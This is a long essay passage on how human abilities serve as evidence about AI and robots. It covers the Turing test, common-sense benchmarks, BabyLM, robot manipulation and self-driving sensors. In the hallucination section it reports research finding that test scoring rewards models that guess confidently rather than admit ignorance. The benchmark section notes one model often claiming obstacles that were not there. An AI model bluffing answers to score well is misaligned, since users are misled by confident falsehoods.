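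The test had also leaked into the training data. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) cite a count that found 58 per cent of the test's items in one large collection of training text. Their own experiments used WinoGrande, a successor with about 44,000 problems, on which people score 94 per cent and GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent in 2023. When they reworded the sentences, every model they tested did worse, and the largest version of Llama 2 fell from 78 to 70 per cent. Memorised answers explained little of the fall. However, the rewording also changed how they calculated the scores, so it is hard to know how much of the fall came from weak understanding.

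Levesque observed that people use common sense to solve these sentences and inferred that any successful solver would need it. Early researchers had made the same inference about chess. In both cases, the human example was a good guide to whether a machine could do the task, but not to what else the machine could do.

### Five minutes with a stranger

Conversation is harder to prepare for because the judge can bring up anything. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers to play the imitation game in roughly the form Turing described (Jones and Bergen 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*). In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. If judges could not tell them apart, they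 would choose the machine about half the time.

| Machine | Share of judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without | 21% |

The persona was an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With it, GPT-4.5 convinced judges more often than the real people did. That far exceeded Turing's forecast for 2000, which was that judges would still be right up to 70 per cent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was only a prediction, though many people treat it as the pass mark. Turing's standard was how often a judge would mistake a man for a woman in the same game.

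To address the complaint that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of its games. Llama again won 56 per cent, and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

The dependence on a persona is a more serious problem. Without one, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges mostly made small talk and paid attention to style, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can pass for a stranger in a casual chat, but much weaker evidence that it is as intelligent as a person.

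Judges have done better in other test designs. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told machines from humans with 72 per cent accuracy. The machines' messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which must have helped. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly picked out the real online discussion 61 per cent of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on tasks that included conversation, captions and word association. They describe the gap as narrowing but not closed.

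### Walking to the car wash

In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges who identified a witness as human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right. A language model is trained on so much text that it has to fake ignorance, and when it does lack a fact, it may invent one. Its training encourages this, because learning to continue text teaches it what an answer looks like, even when it doesn't have the answer.

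Later training can make the habit worse. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, guessing earns an average of about 1/365 of a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess. If this is right, a good part of the problem comes from how people mark the tests, and developers can reduce it by deducting points for wrong answers.

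Practical common sense has also remained uneven. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and in a later check only 5 of 53 models reliably gave the right answer, which is to drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Six favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their answers seemed to reflect a trade-off between the need for the car and the short distance, although the car has to be at the car wash however close it is.

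A right answer can mislead too, because a model might say "drive" simply out of caution. To check this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions, much as Levesque had done. In one version an unstated fact rules out the tempting answer, and in the other a small edit removes the obstacle, for example by turning a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. They scored each model by its selectivity:

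*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R)

*p*(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding option when the obstacle applies, and *p*(R) is how often it does so after the edit removes the obstacle. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always gives the cautious answer scores 0.

| | Obstacle applies | Obstacle removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
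| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle but often reported one that wasn't there. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which their raters agreed. One model still matched it, so it is hard to argue that language models are incapable of this sort of reasoning.

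All ten models in that comparison are older than GPT-6. The models tested on *Humanity's First Exam* in November made most of their mistakes with pictures. Mistakes with plain language have become less common, but the remaining ones are odd for a system trained on more text than any person could read.

### A child's share of words

Children hear somewhere between 2 and 7 million words a year. Even at the top of that range, a twelve-year-old has heard 84 million, so 100 million is a generous round figure. Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed the Turing test, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words:

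11,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 110,000

The model needed about 110,000 times as many words as the child. A child who heard 7 million words a year would take about 1.6 million years to hear as many words as the model needed.

This comparison is a little unfair because the model also learned chemistry, several programming languages and a good deal of law, which nobody expects of a twelve-year-old. In 2023, Alex Warstadt and other researchers started BabyLM, a yearly competition, to find out how much text a machine needs to learn language itself. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Much of the organisers' own collection is transcribed speech, including speech to children. It also contains children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles. The tests cover grammar, understanding and the ability to generalise.

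The results were better than the ratio would suggest. In one test the model is given two nearly identical sentences, such as "The cats on the mat are asleep" and "The cats on the mat is asleep", and has to pick the grammatical one. The best entries in the first two rounds did this about 85 per cent of the time. Across all the tests, the 2023 winners outscored models trained on trillions of words, though no BabyLM entry can chat like a twelve-year-old. Learning English grammar evidently doesn't take trillions of words, so most of the extra text must go toward other things, such as facts and the ability to follow an argument.

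The entrants also found no way to imitate how children learn. Many of them gave the model easy text first and harder text later, as a parent might, but this mostly failed to help. The successful teams changed the network's design and its training task. Entrants could also show the model the same text many times, whereas children don't hear conversation that way. The 2024 organisers found that entries trained with more computing tended to score higher. In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text and added a version of the contest in which a model could learn by interacting with another one.

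Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected in 2024 that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. His calculation runs as follows:

1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 million bytes a second.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 10^15 bytes.
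4. A large language model learns from about 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes.

On these figures the child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model. The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. For two eyes that is 2.5 million bytes a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure, which reduces the four-year-old's total to about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. At about 4 bytes of ordinary text per token, that is also about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes, so with these inputs the child and the model have received about the same amount of data.

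Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, because most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment earlier, while a sentence is already a summary of something. Blind children are a better test of whether vision explains why children need so few words. If it were the main reason, blind children should need vastly more, and they don't. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied several in the 1980s and found that they learned to talk well and even used words like "look" and "see" sensibly. Adding pictures has not helped in BabyLM so far, since no entry in the 2024 contest for models that learn from text and images beat the organisers' own example models. But captioned pictures provide much less than a child gets from living in a house. LeCun's main claim was that text alone won't teach a machine how the physical world works, and blind children are no evidence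 against that, because they can touch and move things.

A child learns to talk from a tiny amount of language, while the machines that now talk fluently learned from more text than any person could hear or read. Someone in 1960 who took children as proof that fluent machines were possible would have been right. But if they had also taken children as a guide to the method, they would have looked for a program that could learn to talk from a hundred million words, which nobody has built. The method that worked needed trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons. Robots had no comparable store of recorded hand movements to learn from.

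## Manipulation: the same robot driven by a person and by software

A robot may fail to unload a dishwasher because its hands are too clumsy or because its software can't use them well. Engineers can often find out which by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms and grippers from a distance, usually with hand controllers, a headset or a second pair of arms that the robot copies. If the person can unload the dishwasher this way, the robot's body is good enough for the job, and better software could do it without the person.

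In the best-known film of this kind, from 2008, a Stanford robot called PR1 swept a floor, dusted cabinets, unloaded a dishwasher, and opened a beer and handed it to a man on a couch, while an engineer controlled every movement. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, was still showing the clip to audiences in 2017. According to Gulf News' *Researchers quit Musk for robotics start-up*, Abbeel took it as proof that robot hardware was already nimble enough for housework and lacked only the software.

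PR1 was also fairly cheap. Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics* reports that the team had a $50,000 prototype after about 18 months of work. The team worked out how strong the arms had to be from everyday objects such as a frying pan and a jug of milk. Springs carried the weight of the arms, as on a garage door, so the motors could be weak enough to be safe around people. Kenneth Salisbury, who led the project, thought it would be "a while" before anyone could tell a robot to do the dishes.

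Some of his colleagues were more hopeful. Eric Berger, who helped build PR1, told Scientific American that all-purpose robots had been "five or 10 years from happening for about 50 years", but that he was confident of real progress in the next decade. *Household robots are moving from science fiction to reality* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) quotes Andrew Ng, who had worked with Salisbury on the project, as saying that the technology was "much closer than most people think". By then PR1's successor, the PR2, could fold clothes and bake cookies, though it was too slow and expensive for most buyers. Ng's remark is too vague to score, but the teleoperation films, like the example of human hands, did not show how long the software would take to develop.

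### What an operator can hide

In *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), Eric Jang, who then worked on robots at Google, found it sobering how little had changed in the 12 years since the tidying film. He also pointed out a flaw in films of this kind. One shows a robot called Stretch pulling clothes out of a dryer, but Jang thought its camera couldn't see inside the drum. A person operating the robot can do the job anyway, but software that relied on that camera would have trouble telling whether the dryer was empty. The film shows that the arm is good enough for the job but hides the fact that the sensors aren't.

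A stricter version of the test limits the operator to the robot's sensor data. In the Heaphy project, which IEEE Spectrum describes, people controlled a PR2 through a web browser. A 2012 video showed how they could steer it around an office, take a bottle from a refrigerator and unload a dryer. So the PR2's sensors were good enough for those chores, at least when a person interpreted the images.

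The people making a film also naturally pick a chore the robot can do, and a successful film is evidence about one chore in one room. Jang's own dryer had a door that opened the other way, close to a wall, and the PR2's base would have blocked it. Neither the PR2 nor Stretch could crouch to pick lint off the floor under a table or stand on a chair to change a light bulb.

Failure under human control is harder to interpret. In October 2025, 1X showed its household robot, NEO, to Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal*. A person wearing a headset controlled the robot, which took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher and two minutes to fold a sweater. The remote control may have been at fault, rather than the robot's hands. *Flash ALOHA* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that delays, awkward controls and the lack of touch feedback make operators move slowly and carefully. Software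 that learns from recordings of those operators then moves slowly as well.

The Flash ALOHA team at Stanford got rid of the remote control. It fixed scissor-like handles to a pair of robot grippers, and people used them to move the robot's own arms through each task. Motors cancelled the weight of the arms. The operators could see the objects directly, feel them through the handles and hear them touch. After 50 recordings of a task, the robot did it alone.

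| Task | Time limit for the person guiding the arms | Robot alone, time | Robot alone, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull apart two stacked cups | 4 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 90% |
| Fit a battery into a remote control | 7 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 85% |
| Move a cup, bowl, spoon and plate to a tray | 6 seconds | 6.8 seconds | 100% |

The robot also folded a pair of shorts in about six seconds and succeeded every time. Yao and colleagues say these speeds are close to an average person's, and that the robot took less than half as long as systems trained by teleoperation. It reached these speeds with grippers that have only two fingers each, so much of the slowness that viewers associate with robots comes from how people control and train them. The tasks were very tidy, though, with the shorts starting flat on the table and the cups somewhere along a 15-centimetre strip of tape.

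### Towels and a Rubik's cube

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Abbeel and others at Berkeley programmed a prototype PR2 to fold towels it had never seen (Ness, 2010, *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*). The robot picked a towel from a pile, turned it in front of two cameras, and looked for two neighbouring corners. Once it held those, it could fold the towel on a table with standard factory methods. Finding the corners was the hard part, because most vision programs of the time assumed rigid objects, and a crumpled towel can take almost any shape.

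The robot folded all 50 towels in the test. Michigan Public (2015) reports that it took 20 minutes per towel at first and a minute and a half later on. The same robot became about thirteen times faster, so the limits of its arms did not account for most of the original 20 minutes. After years of work, it could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie. In 2022 another Berkeley group's robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour and succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The record for towels and shirts supports Abbeel's reading of the 2008 film fairly well, but it also shows that "only the software" can take a decade or more of research.

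OpenAI took on a much harder finger-control problem in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Conventional software worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network learned in simulation how to turn them with a five-fingered hand. Whenever the network could handle one version of the simulated hand and cube, the training program varied the friction, sizes and other conditions more widely, so that the real hand would fall within the range the network had practised on.

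The team tested each network in ten attempts on the real hand. The best network had a success rate of 60 per cent on a cube that needed 15 face turns and 20 per cent on one that needed 26. Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns. The hand kept turning faces when the team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked it with a toy giraffe.

Those scores depended on electronics inside the cube that tracked the position of its faces. When cameras had to do this instead, the same network and hand managed 20 per cent of the easier cubes and none of the hardest. A person holding the cube would have no trouble seeing how its faces were positioned, so part of the failure lay in perception. The results were also fragile. When the team reran an earlier network that had learned to turn a plain block, its average fell from about 19 successful turns to 4, presumably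 because the hand and the simulation had changed.

OpenAI did not test the hand with a person controlling it, and a person operating that many joints remotely might well have done worse. That possibility is another reason not to treat an operator's best effort as the limit of what a robot's body can do. The network got no touch readings from the fingertips, so the experiment shows that some dexterity is possible without touch, though the hand often dropped the cube.

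### Learning from recorded movements

Jang filmed himself opening a bag of dates and counted about 14 separate skills in 36 seconds, such as adjusting his grip when the bag slipped. Google's teams had needed two to three years to teach robots one of those skills, grasping. At that rate, a single team would need 26 to 39 years to teach the other 13 one at a time, and would then still have to combine them all.

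Today's systems mostly avoid this by not dividing the task up. In Flash ALOHA, which is typical in this respect, the method works as follows:

1. A person moves the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and the positions of the joints 50 times a second.
2. A neural network trains on the recordings until it can predict the next stretch of joint positions from the current images and positions.
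3. When the robot works alone, its motors move to the predicted positions, the cameras take new pictures, and the network predicts again.

Written as a formula, the network learns

π(*q*ₜ₊₁, …, *q*ₜ₊ₖ | *I*ₜ, *q*ₜ)

which is the probability of the next *k* sets of joint positions *q*, given the images *I* and joint positions at time *t*. Predicting a whole stretch at once helps because every prediction is slightly wrong. A small error can carry the arm somewhere that no recording covers, where the next prediction will be worse, and fewer predictions give errors fewer chances to build up. This is distribution shift again, and it can enter in less obvious ways. The Flash ALOHA recordings show human hands on the grippers, and those hands are missing when the robot works alone. Blacking out that part of every image raised success with the battery from 75 to 85 per cent.

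*Mobile ALOHA* (2024) applied the same method to a mobile robot. It put two arms on a wheeled base, which the operator pushed along while moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copied. The robot could do more chores under a person's control than under software control. In January 2024 Zipeng Fu, one of its builders, posted videos of the team using it to do laundry, vacuum, load a dishwasher and, as in 2008, open a beer. On its own, the robot did seven tasks for which it had recordings. It wiped up spilt wine 95 per cent of the time, rinsed a pan 80 per cent of the time, and cooked and served a shrimp 40 per cent of the time.

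The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence has tried to increase the number of tasks software can do by training one network on many tasks and several kinds of robot. Its first model, π₀, appeared in 2024. The company took a network already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. Stanford HAI notes that π₀ could fold laundry on different robots without separate training for each.

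A robot trained only to copy people also copies their hesitations, and it gets no examples of how to recover from mistakes that people don't make. In November 2025 the company therefore added practice to its training, in a model called π\*₀.₆. The robot attempts a task, and a person takes over to correct it when it goes wrong. A second network learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, and the main network learns to choose actions that bring it closer rather than set it back. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the work the robot finished in an hour and roughly halved its failures. The robots and sensors didn't change, so all of this gain came from software.

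Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on this work, because every recording requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation. Robot datasets are far smaller than language datasets. Reading Llama 3.1's training text aloud would take more than a billion hours, about a hundred thousand times the length of the recordings used to train π₀.

But robots no longer lack experience by a child's standards. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has people operate about 100 humanoid robots for up to 17 hours a day. At full use that is 1,700 hours a day, so in ten days the fleet would collect more hours than the 16,000 a four-year-old has been awake. No robot has a four-year-old's general skill with their hands. Either the robots learn much less from each hour than a child does, or the recordings leave out something the child gets.

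### In other people's homes

A robot trained and tested in the same kitchen may have learned little that applies to other kitchens. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π₀.₅ model in homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms. Trained on recordings from about 100 other homes, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test home, which is good evidence that training in varied homes can prepare a robot for unfamiliar ones. It still made plenty of mistakes. The later model with added practice folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and made espresso for 13 hours. These long runs are much closer to useful work than a short film is, but they don't show that the robot can match a shop employee, the standard in the surveys of AI researchers.

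The figure people quote most often for housework is far lower. The highlights of Stanford HAI's 2026 report say that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of "real household tasks", and ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026) repeated this as a success rate for tasks like folding laundry or washing dishes. The number comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, in which software controls a simulated robot in simulated homes. The tasks are real only in the sense that people in surveys said they wanted robots to do them. The best team in the 2025 contest completed 12.4 per cent of the tasks in full and about 26 per cent of the goals within them.

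Stanford HAI sets this beside a score of 89.4 per cent on another test, RLBench, and describes the difference as a gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. RLBench is a simulation as well. Its tasks are short, such as stacking objects, while those in BEHAVIOR-1K are long. Length alone can do a great deal of damage. If a robot has an 89.4 per cent chance at each step and can't retry, its chance of getting through 19 steps is

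0.894¹⁹ ≈ 0.12

or 12 per cent. The two tests use different tasks and robots, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows how a chore can go badly for a robot that is good at each part of it. The 12 per cent figure is fair evidence that software struggles with long chores. It says nothing about real hands, and it doesn't measure how robots perform in anyone's home.

Robots have advanced furthest in paid work where people have made the setting predictable. A factory can deliver the same parts to the same place all day, which removes most of the variety that makes a kitchen hard for a robot. A humanoid robot from the American company Figure spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time, or about one part every 50 seconds. This was a real job, but Stanford HAI still counts it as a pilot project.

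### Rodney Brooks's case for touch

Brooks thinks many of these efforts are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argues that robots trained mainly on visual recordings of people's movements will not become dexterous, because human dexterity depends on touch. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in each case, he argues, engineers began with a signal people already knew how to capture well. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras had long recorded pictures for later viewing, and writing had stored language for thousands of years. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and replay it elsewhere, so a team that wants to train on touch doesn't yet know what to record.

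A human hand produces a lot of sensory information to record. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some nerve endings respond to a gentle dent in the skin, others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, and others to stretching. Muscles and tendons add information about force.

As evidence, Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the task takes her about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match and fumbles with the one she finally gets, although she can still see the matches and feel with the rest of her hand.

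A person controlling a robot is often in a similar position. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on what teleoperation recordings usually lack: force at the wrist, fine control of separate fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than one to three centimetres. Holson notes that handling towels and T-shirts requires none of these. A gripper that only opens and closes can pinch cloth, and a camera can check the grip. If he is right, laundry became the favourite demonstration partly because robots can do it without a sense of touch.

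Robot hands have changed slowly. Most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, and Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. He expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity. But Brian Gerkey, who works on industrial robots at the software company Intrinsic, told LinearB that robot hardware had been "pretty capable" for a long time. Both can be right, since a robot arm that is excellent for moving boxes may have a hand that is very bad at handling buttons.

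### The replies from those who train on video

Figure's answer to the shortage of data is that a humanoid robot can learn from ordinary video of people, because it sees and bends much as they do. Tesla has moved toward the same approach. It trains its robot, Optimus, on recordings of workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick up objects. This is sensible, because recording a person with cameras costs less than having a person operate a robot. But it doesn't address Brooks's main point, since video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

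Readers of Brooks's essay made better objections. One offered as an existence proof a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or a hospital ward needs. He gave the example of reaching into a bag, telling several unseen objects apart and pulling out the right one. This is a good reply, because her life proves that a body without touch can do many things, but the makers of humanoid robots promise everything people do with their hands.

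Another reader pointed out that sceptics had said much the same about language before models learned it from text. Enough video might likewise make up for missing touch. The comparison has some force, but text records an enormous amount of what people know about the world and rarely how hard they squeeze an object. The same reader conceded that nothing like the internet exists for dexterity.

A third suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as ultrasound or infrared, in place of human touch. Brooks said he had no objection to that, only to relying on ordinary cameras. His answer narrows the dispute a good deal, but leaves open whether a robot needs anything like 17,000 receptors or just a few cheap sensors in the right places.

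The match videos show that touch makes lighting a match faster and more reliable, but not that touch is necessary, since the woman did light the match without it. The comparison is also limited because she had spent her life using her fingers with feeling in them and had no time to learn another way. Yao and colleagues mention that robots trained on demonstrations have already lit matches. Picking one match out of a full box, where the woman lost much of her time, may be harder than lighting it.

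Flash ALOHA's battery test is the most interesting case for this dispute. Fitting a battery means pressing it against a spring and then forcing it down, and the robot managed this 85 per cent of the time using cameras and joint readings, without touch sensors. However, the people who taught it could feel the battery through the handles. Touch may have mattered much more for working out the movement than for repeating it. That would help explain why the robot did so well with a familiar battery and remote control, but its success gives little reason to expect the same with an unfamiliar toy whose battery cover sticks.

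Some researchers are trying to record touch directly. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has built a device that holds a robot hand parallel to the wearer's hand, about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and sensors in its fingers record each contact. Brooks says this goes a step beyond visual data but still falls far short of capturing everything a human hand feels.

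For now, software is the main thing missing for chores that a camera can follow and in which a few centimetres rarely matter, such as clearing a table, emptying a dryer and folding towels. People have done such chores through robots with simple grippers since 2008, and robots have steadily improved at doing them on their own without much change to their hands. Brooks's side has the better case on two of Holson's challenges: finding keys at the bottom of a bag, and hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button. An operator can't see the keys through the robot's cameras, so more skill at the controls wouldn't help.

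Teleoperation can easily miss a different hardware problem, which is that a robot physically able to wash an elderly person or help them out of bed may still be unsafe. Today's walking robots keep their balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and a leg that swings free in a fall can seriously injure someone. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy in its movements rises at least as much, so the small humanoids that people stand beside in videos are a poor guide to the safety of full-sized ones. He advises staying three metres away from full-sized humanoids when they walk, which rules out most nursing.

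Handles like Flash ALOHA's could help test the disputed cases. A person could try the same task twice with one robot, first holding its arms and then operating it remotely through its cameras. If the person can fasten a button only while holding the arms, the gripper is good enough, and the remote operator lacks either touch or good enough controls. If the person fails both times, a lack of training data is probably not the main problem, and the robot needs a better hand.

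## Driving: what deployed cars have shown

Engineers don't need to build robotic hands to automate driving. People have driven cars for more than a century, so the car itself is plainly good enough, and a computer can control the steering and brakes at least as precisely as a person can. The disputes are about the sensors, the onboard computer and the software. At its Autonomy Day event in April 2019, Tesla used the example of human drivers to argue that cameras are the only sensors a car needs, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that the software would be ready the next year.

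### Eyes, a brain and eight cameras

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team, reminded the audience that they had all driven there using their eyes and their own neural networks, according to *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, a transcript of his talk. He added, "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," a dig at lidar, a sensor that most of Tesla's rivals used to measure distance with laser pulses.

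A camera doesn't measure distance, so Karpathy also had to explain how a car could work it out. People compare the views from their two eyes. Animals with eyes on the sides of their heads often bob their heads to get a second view. Even with one eye shut and the head still, a person can judge distance from perspective and the usual size of things. Karpathy showed programs that used similar clues. One rebuilt a street in three dimensions from six seconds of video, and another had learned from Tesla's radar readings to estimate how far away cars were.

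He also argued that lidar does not solve the hard part of driving. A car can't tell from a few laser points whether an object in the road is a plastic bag or a tyre, and people designed signs, traffic lights and lane markings for eyes. This argument is better than the line about lasers, because it would hold even if people did have lasers. But it shows only that a driverless car needs excellent vision, not that vision is enough.

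To train the software, Karpathy relied on the cars that Tesla's customers already owned:

1. The network in one car makes a mistake, such as reporting a bicycle on a car's rear rack as a separate vehicle.
2. Tesla asks its other cars for pictures that look similar.
3. People label those pictures correctly. Sometimes the recording supplies the label, because if a car in the next lane cuts in, the earlier frames become examples of a car about to cut in.
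4. Tesla retrains the network and runs it in customers' cars without letting it steer, to compare its predictions with what happens.

Karpathy conceded that a person who sees one Japanese spaniel can pick out others, while a network needs thousands of pictures. Tesla's answer was to collect an enormous amount of data. According to Andrew Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, it had over a billion miles of driving data in 2019, when Waymo had about 10 million. (Miller, a historian, used to work for Sidewalk Labs, which shares an owner with Waymo.)

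### Musk's dates

New Atlas reported that Musk told the same audience that lidar was "a fool's errand" and that anyone relying on it was doomed. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), he expected the software to have all its features by the end of 2019 and to stop needing the driver's constant attention around the second quarter of 2020. He also predicted that over a million Teslas with "full self-driving hardware" would be on the road by mid-2020.

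In July 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that Tesla had spent at least a year trying to merge its separate programs for highways and city streets, and that Musk had postponed the result so often that he no longer gave regular dates. The share of American buyers who paid for the self-driving option had fallen from 50 per cent at the end of 2019 to 14 per cent. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car to watch for trouble. In October, Musk said these monitors would be gone by the end of the year. In December, CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) described the year's rollout as a failure.

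But by June 2026 Tesla had fully driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). So cameras and a neural network are enough to run a driverless service, as Karpathy said. The service started about six years after Musk's date, and its fleet in December 2026 was about 1,300 vehicles, not a million. Private owners still have to supervise their cars. Tesla may sell its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to the public by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would have no way to use it.

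In his talk, Karpathy explains why Tesla should improve faster than its rivals, but he doesn't estimate how much more the software had to improve. Without that estimate, there was no basis for predicting a date.

### The autobahn and the desert

Engineers had tried automated driving with cameras alone long before Tesla did. In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted cameras and computers to two Mercedes saloons, which drove on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour and overtook other cars. Miller describes a 1,600-kilometre journey in 1995 on which the system did 95 per cent of the driving and a person did the other 80 kilometres.

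Slow computers were the main constraint. Dickmanns saved computation by processing only the parts of the picture that seemed to matter. His program also needed several video frames to judge the distance to another car, which was too slow when a car cut in at motorway speed.

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. No vehicle finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm got furthest, driving 7.4 miles before getting stuck on a rock. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, an average of about 19 miles an hour.

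Both Sandstorm and Stanley had cameras, lidar and radar. Miller credits Stanley's success to software that combined their readings into one consistent model of the surroundings. When dust blocked the camera and the lidar, for example, radar could still detect metal obstacles. The comparison is imperfect because the route changed between 2004 and 2005 and each team arranged its sensors differently. But Sandstorm returned in 2005 with some new equipment and finished second, so the kind of sensor is unlikely to explain the failures of 2004.

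Also in 2004, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, about which work computers would take over. They expected people to keep tasks such as turning left across oncoming traffic, because a driver weighs so many things at once that the two economists could hardly imagine anyone finding the rules. Three years later, in DARPA's next race, cars handled intersections with other moving traffic in a mock city. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, did so largely with rules people had written, helped by 11 lidars and sensors that cost over $250,000.

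In 2007, Levy and Murnane could still have said that ordinary streets were out of reach, because a mock city is much easier to drive in than a real one. They can't say so now that Waymo runs self-driving taxis in real cities. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers covering the same distance in those cities would have had about 404. Few sceptical forecasts about AI have failed so clearly, although Levy and Murnane gave no date for theirs.

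### What eyes prove about cameras

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts Tesla's premise. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* quotes him as saying that people can drive with just their eyes, "so there's that proof of existence". He thinks cameras alone are reasonable for a car that assists a driver or only has to match a human one. For a car that has to be much safer than people, he says, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". More training makes such a car safer for a while, but it can't prevent crashes caused by things the sensors never picked up.

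Human drivers show only that human-level safety is possible with eyes. Nobody drives with a tenth of the average crash rate in all conditions for millions of miles, so human driving doesn't show that eyes are enough for that level of safety. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company's models had far better perception with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Axios doesn't think this settles the matter, and notes that Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted the standards the company recommends.

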